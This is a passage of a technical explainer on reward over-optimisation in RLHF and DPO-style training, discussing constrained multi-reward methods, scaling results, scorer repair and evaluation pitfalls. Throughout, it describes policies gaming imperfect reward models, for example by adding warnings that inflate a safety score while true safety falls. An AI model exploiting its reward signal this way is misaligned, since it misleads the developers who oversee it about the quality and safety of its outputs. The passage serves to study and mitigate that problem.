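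In one study, researchers trained policies on each of two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, and the researchers called the reward value at the peak the proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards together. The surface peaked at reward values different from the two proxy points, so the level at which one reward stops tracking quality depends on the other. A limit that works for a safety score alone may therefore be wrong once the developer adds a score for brevity. *The Perfect Blend* similarly argues that a single early-stopping point is impractical for several reward models, because each may have its own flaws.

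The team then tried to hold each reward at its proxy point while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Each reward has a multiplier, as the cost does in Safe RLHF, but this multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots its target. In another version, each reward must reach its target but may exceed it.

Both versions produced higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, and the one with exact targets was slightly better at the end of training. Each approach had ten preliminary runs, either to choose the fixed weights or to find the proxy points. When training lasted three times as long, the version with exact targets was also more stable than fixed weights. Raising or lowering its targets by 10 per cent reduced quality, and targets from the joint surface worked better than the separate proxy points.

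A more direct way to cap the rewards, which maximised their weighted sum while keeping each one below its proxy point, was less successful. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also tested a search that adjusts the targets during a single run. It performed well and saved a lot of computation, although it sometimes settled on suboptimal targets.

These experiments cover one small model, one task and two rewards, and no people rated the responses. They also use the same quality measure to find the targets and compare the methods. The results show that constraints can keep rewards near a known good point, but finding that point requires measuring quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, so that comparison does not test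 how several rewards interact.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct methods have this problem too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same log-ratios. For each method and model size, they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

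As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues also fit these win rates well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, so length was not the only cause.

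Lambert suggests that over-optimisation is easier to manage in direct methods because they allow fixed KL distances. But in these experiments the smallest model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones at the same settings, so choosing $\beta$ does not by itself determine the distance.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the finite set of comparisons, which leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contains two comparisons between the first two, with one win each. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. Each could get 50 per cent, but each could also get 1 per cent, with the other 98 per cent going to the third answer, which was never compared with anything.

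A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would have no better basis for scoring the third answer. Ordinary DPO never generates that answer during training, but in RLHF the policy would generate it and the reward model would score it, so a developer could notice an absurdly high score.

The experiments used one overall preference per pair, but the same problem arises with several objectives. MODPO scores only responses already in the dataset, so training cannot search for new responses that exploit the scorer's errors. Errors on the existing responses still affect the training target in proportion to the objective's weight. In the keyless-entry example, the safety model overrates the full answer with warnings by 0.8. With a safety weight of 0.6, this shifts the target gap between that answer and a correctly scored one by 0.48.

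### Repairing one scorer

If a developer suspects that the safety model over-rewards warnings, they can score pairs of responses that differ only in their warnings to see whether the warnings raise the safety score. They can then retrain the safety model on pairs that correct the mistake. The helpfulness model stays the same, although the new safety scores may have a different spread and need a new weight. The policy also needs another round of reinforcement learning, because it has learned to exploit the old score.

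With DPO on fixed pairs, the developer would add the same corrective pairs to the dataset and train the policy again. The labelling work is the same, but an explicit reward model lets the developer test the correction before training a policy. An implicit reward is a poor substitute for this test, since Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship, for DPO and SLiC, between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy's summaries. A team that keeps separate DPO policies for helpfulness and safety would only have to retrain the safety policy.

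A developer can also limit a score without knowing which attribute causes the error. In the keyless-entry example, capping scored safety at 0.9 removes the advantage of the answer with warnings, and the partial answer wins for every safety weight above 0.3 and below 1. With $\beta = 0.02$ and a safety weight of 0.6, average true safety rises from 0.39 to 0.82. The developer still needs outside evidence of where the score stops tracking safety to choose the cap. In ordinary DPO, the developer can stop training earlier or strengthen the KL penalty, but either step limits what the policy learns about every objective.

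Another option is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about a response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a practical remedy, often using an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example. An ensemble can expose errors on which its members disagree, but if the people who labelled the data consistently over-rewarded warnings, all the members are likely to repeat the mistake.

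Testing one scorer by the overall success of the current policy's responses can also mislead, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show. Suppose a response to a maths problem succeeds only if it has the right answer in the right format. The test measures how often the format scorer ranks a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. As the policy masters the format, most of the remaining failures are well-formatted wrong answers, and even a perfect format scorer cannot distinguish these from successes. If $q$ is the share of failures that are correctly formatted, a perfect format scorer gets a result of

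$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

In an experiment on school maths problems, training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, so a perfect scorer's result would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The actual scorer's result fell from 0.92 to 0.51. It still ranked successes above badly formatted responses more than 99 per cent of the time, and the policy's success rate rose from 30 to 65 per cent during the same training.

A worse scorer can also do better on the test. On a dataset of short texts labelled for emotions, Cieślak and Łubiński counted a text as a success if it expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A scorer for annoyance alone got 0.679 on the same kind of ranking measure for detecting the absence of annoyance, but only 0.442 on the overall test. Mixing in a signal about gratitude lowered the first figure to 0.570 and raised the second to 0.681.

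A developer who trusts the overall test might therefore retrain a good scorer on the current policy's responses, which contain few of the failures it is supposed to detect. In a study on an electrocardiogram benchmark, such retraining made the scorer less accurate on responses from other models and increased violations of the requirement it was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of those failures in the data prevented both problems. For a safety model, this means keeping unsafe responses in its test and retraining data even after the policy has almost stopped producing them.

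### Pareto fronts drawn with the training scorers

If the reward models used in training also measure the results, over-optimisation looks like improvement. In the keyless-entry example, the full answer with warnings scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, which puts it on the apparent Pareto front. Its true safety is 0.2, so both the partial answer and the plain full answer are better choices. With the weaker KL penalty, the trade-off would look smooth, with measured safety rising as the weight on safety increased, even though true safety was falling.

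A second reward model may share the first one's errors. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other model's score. This method can detect errors that come from the particular pairs in one half of the data, but it is much less likely to detect a preference for warnings that the labellers expressed in both halves.

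Shared data also affects the evidence on MODPO. In both of their experiments, Tsoi and Dönmez scored the policies with models trained on the same data as the policies or on closely related data. They argue that a constant bias in the evaluator would change the level of the scores but not the comparison between a trained policy and its reference model. That is true of a constant bias, but a bias towards length or warnings grows as the policy writes more of either, so it can change the shape of a front as well as its position. Tsoi and Dönmez call for an independent evaluator to settle whether the objectives in their GPT-4-rated data really conflict.

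To check a front, a developer needs new responses from the policy at every weight, with each objective judged separately by people or by a model trained on different data. The instructions should define each quality so that raters don't base the safety rating on a good overall impression. The prompts should include cases designed to expose likely scorer errors, such as dangerous instructions with and without warnings, and the developer should report length and repetition with the results. If the developer uses these judgments to choose the weights or to decide when to stop training, the final policy needs new judgments that played no part in those choices.
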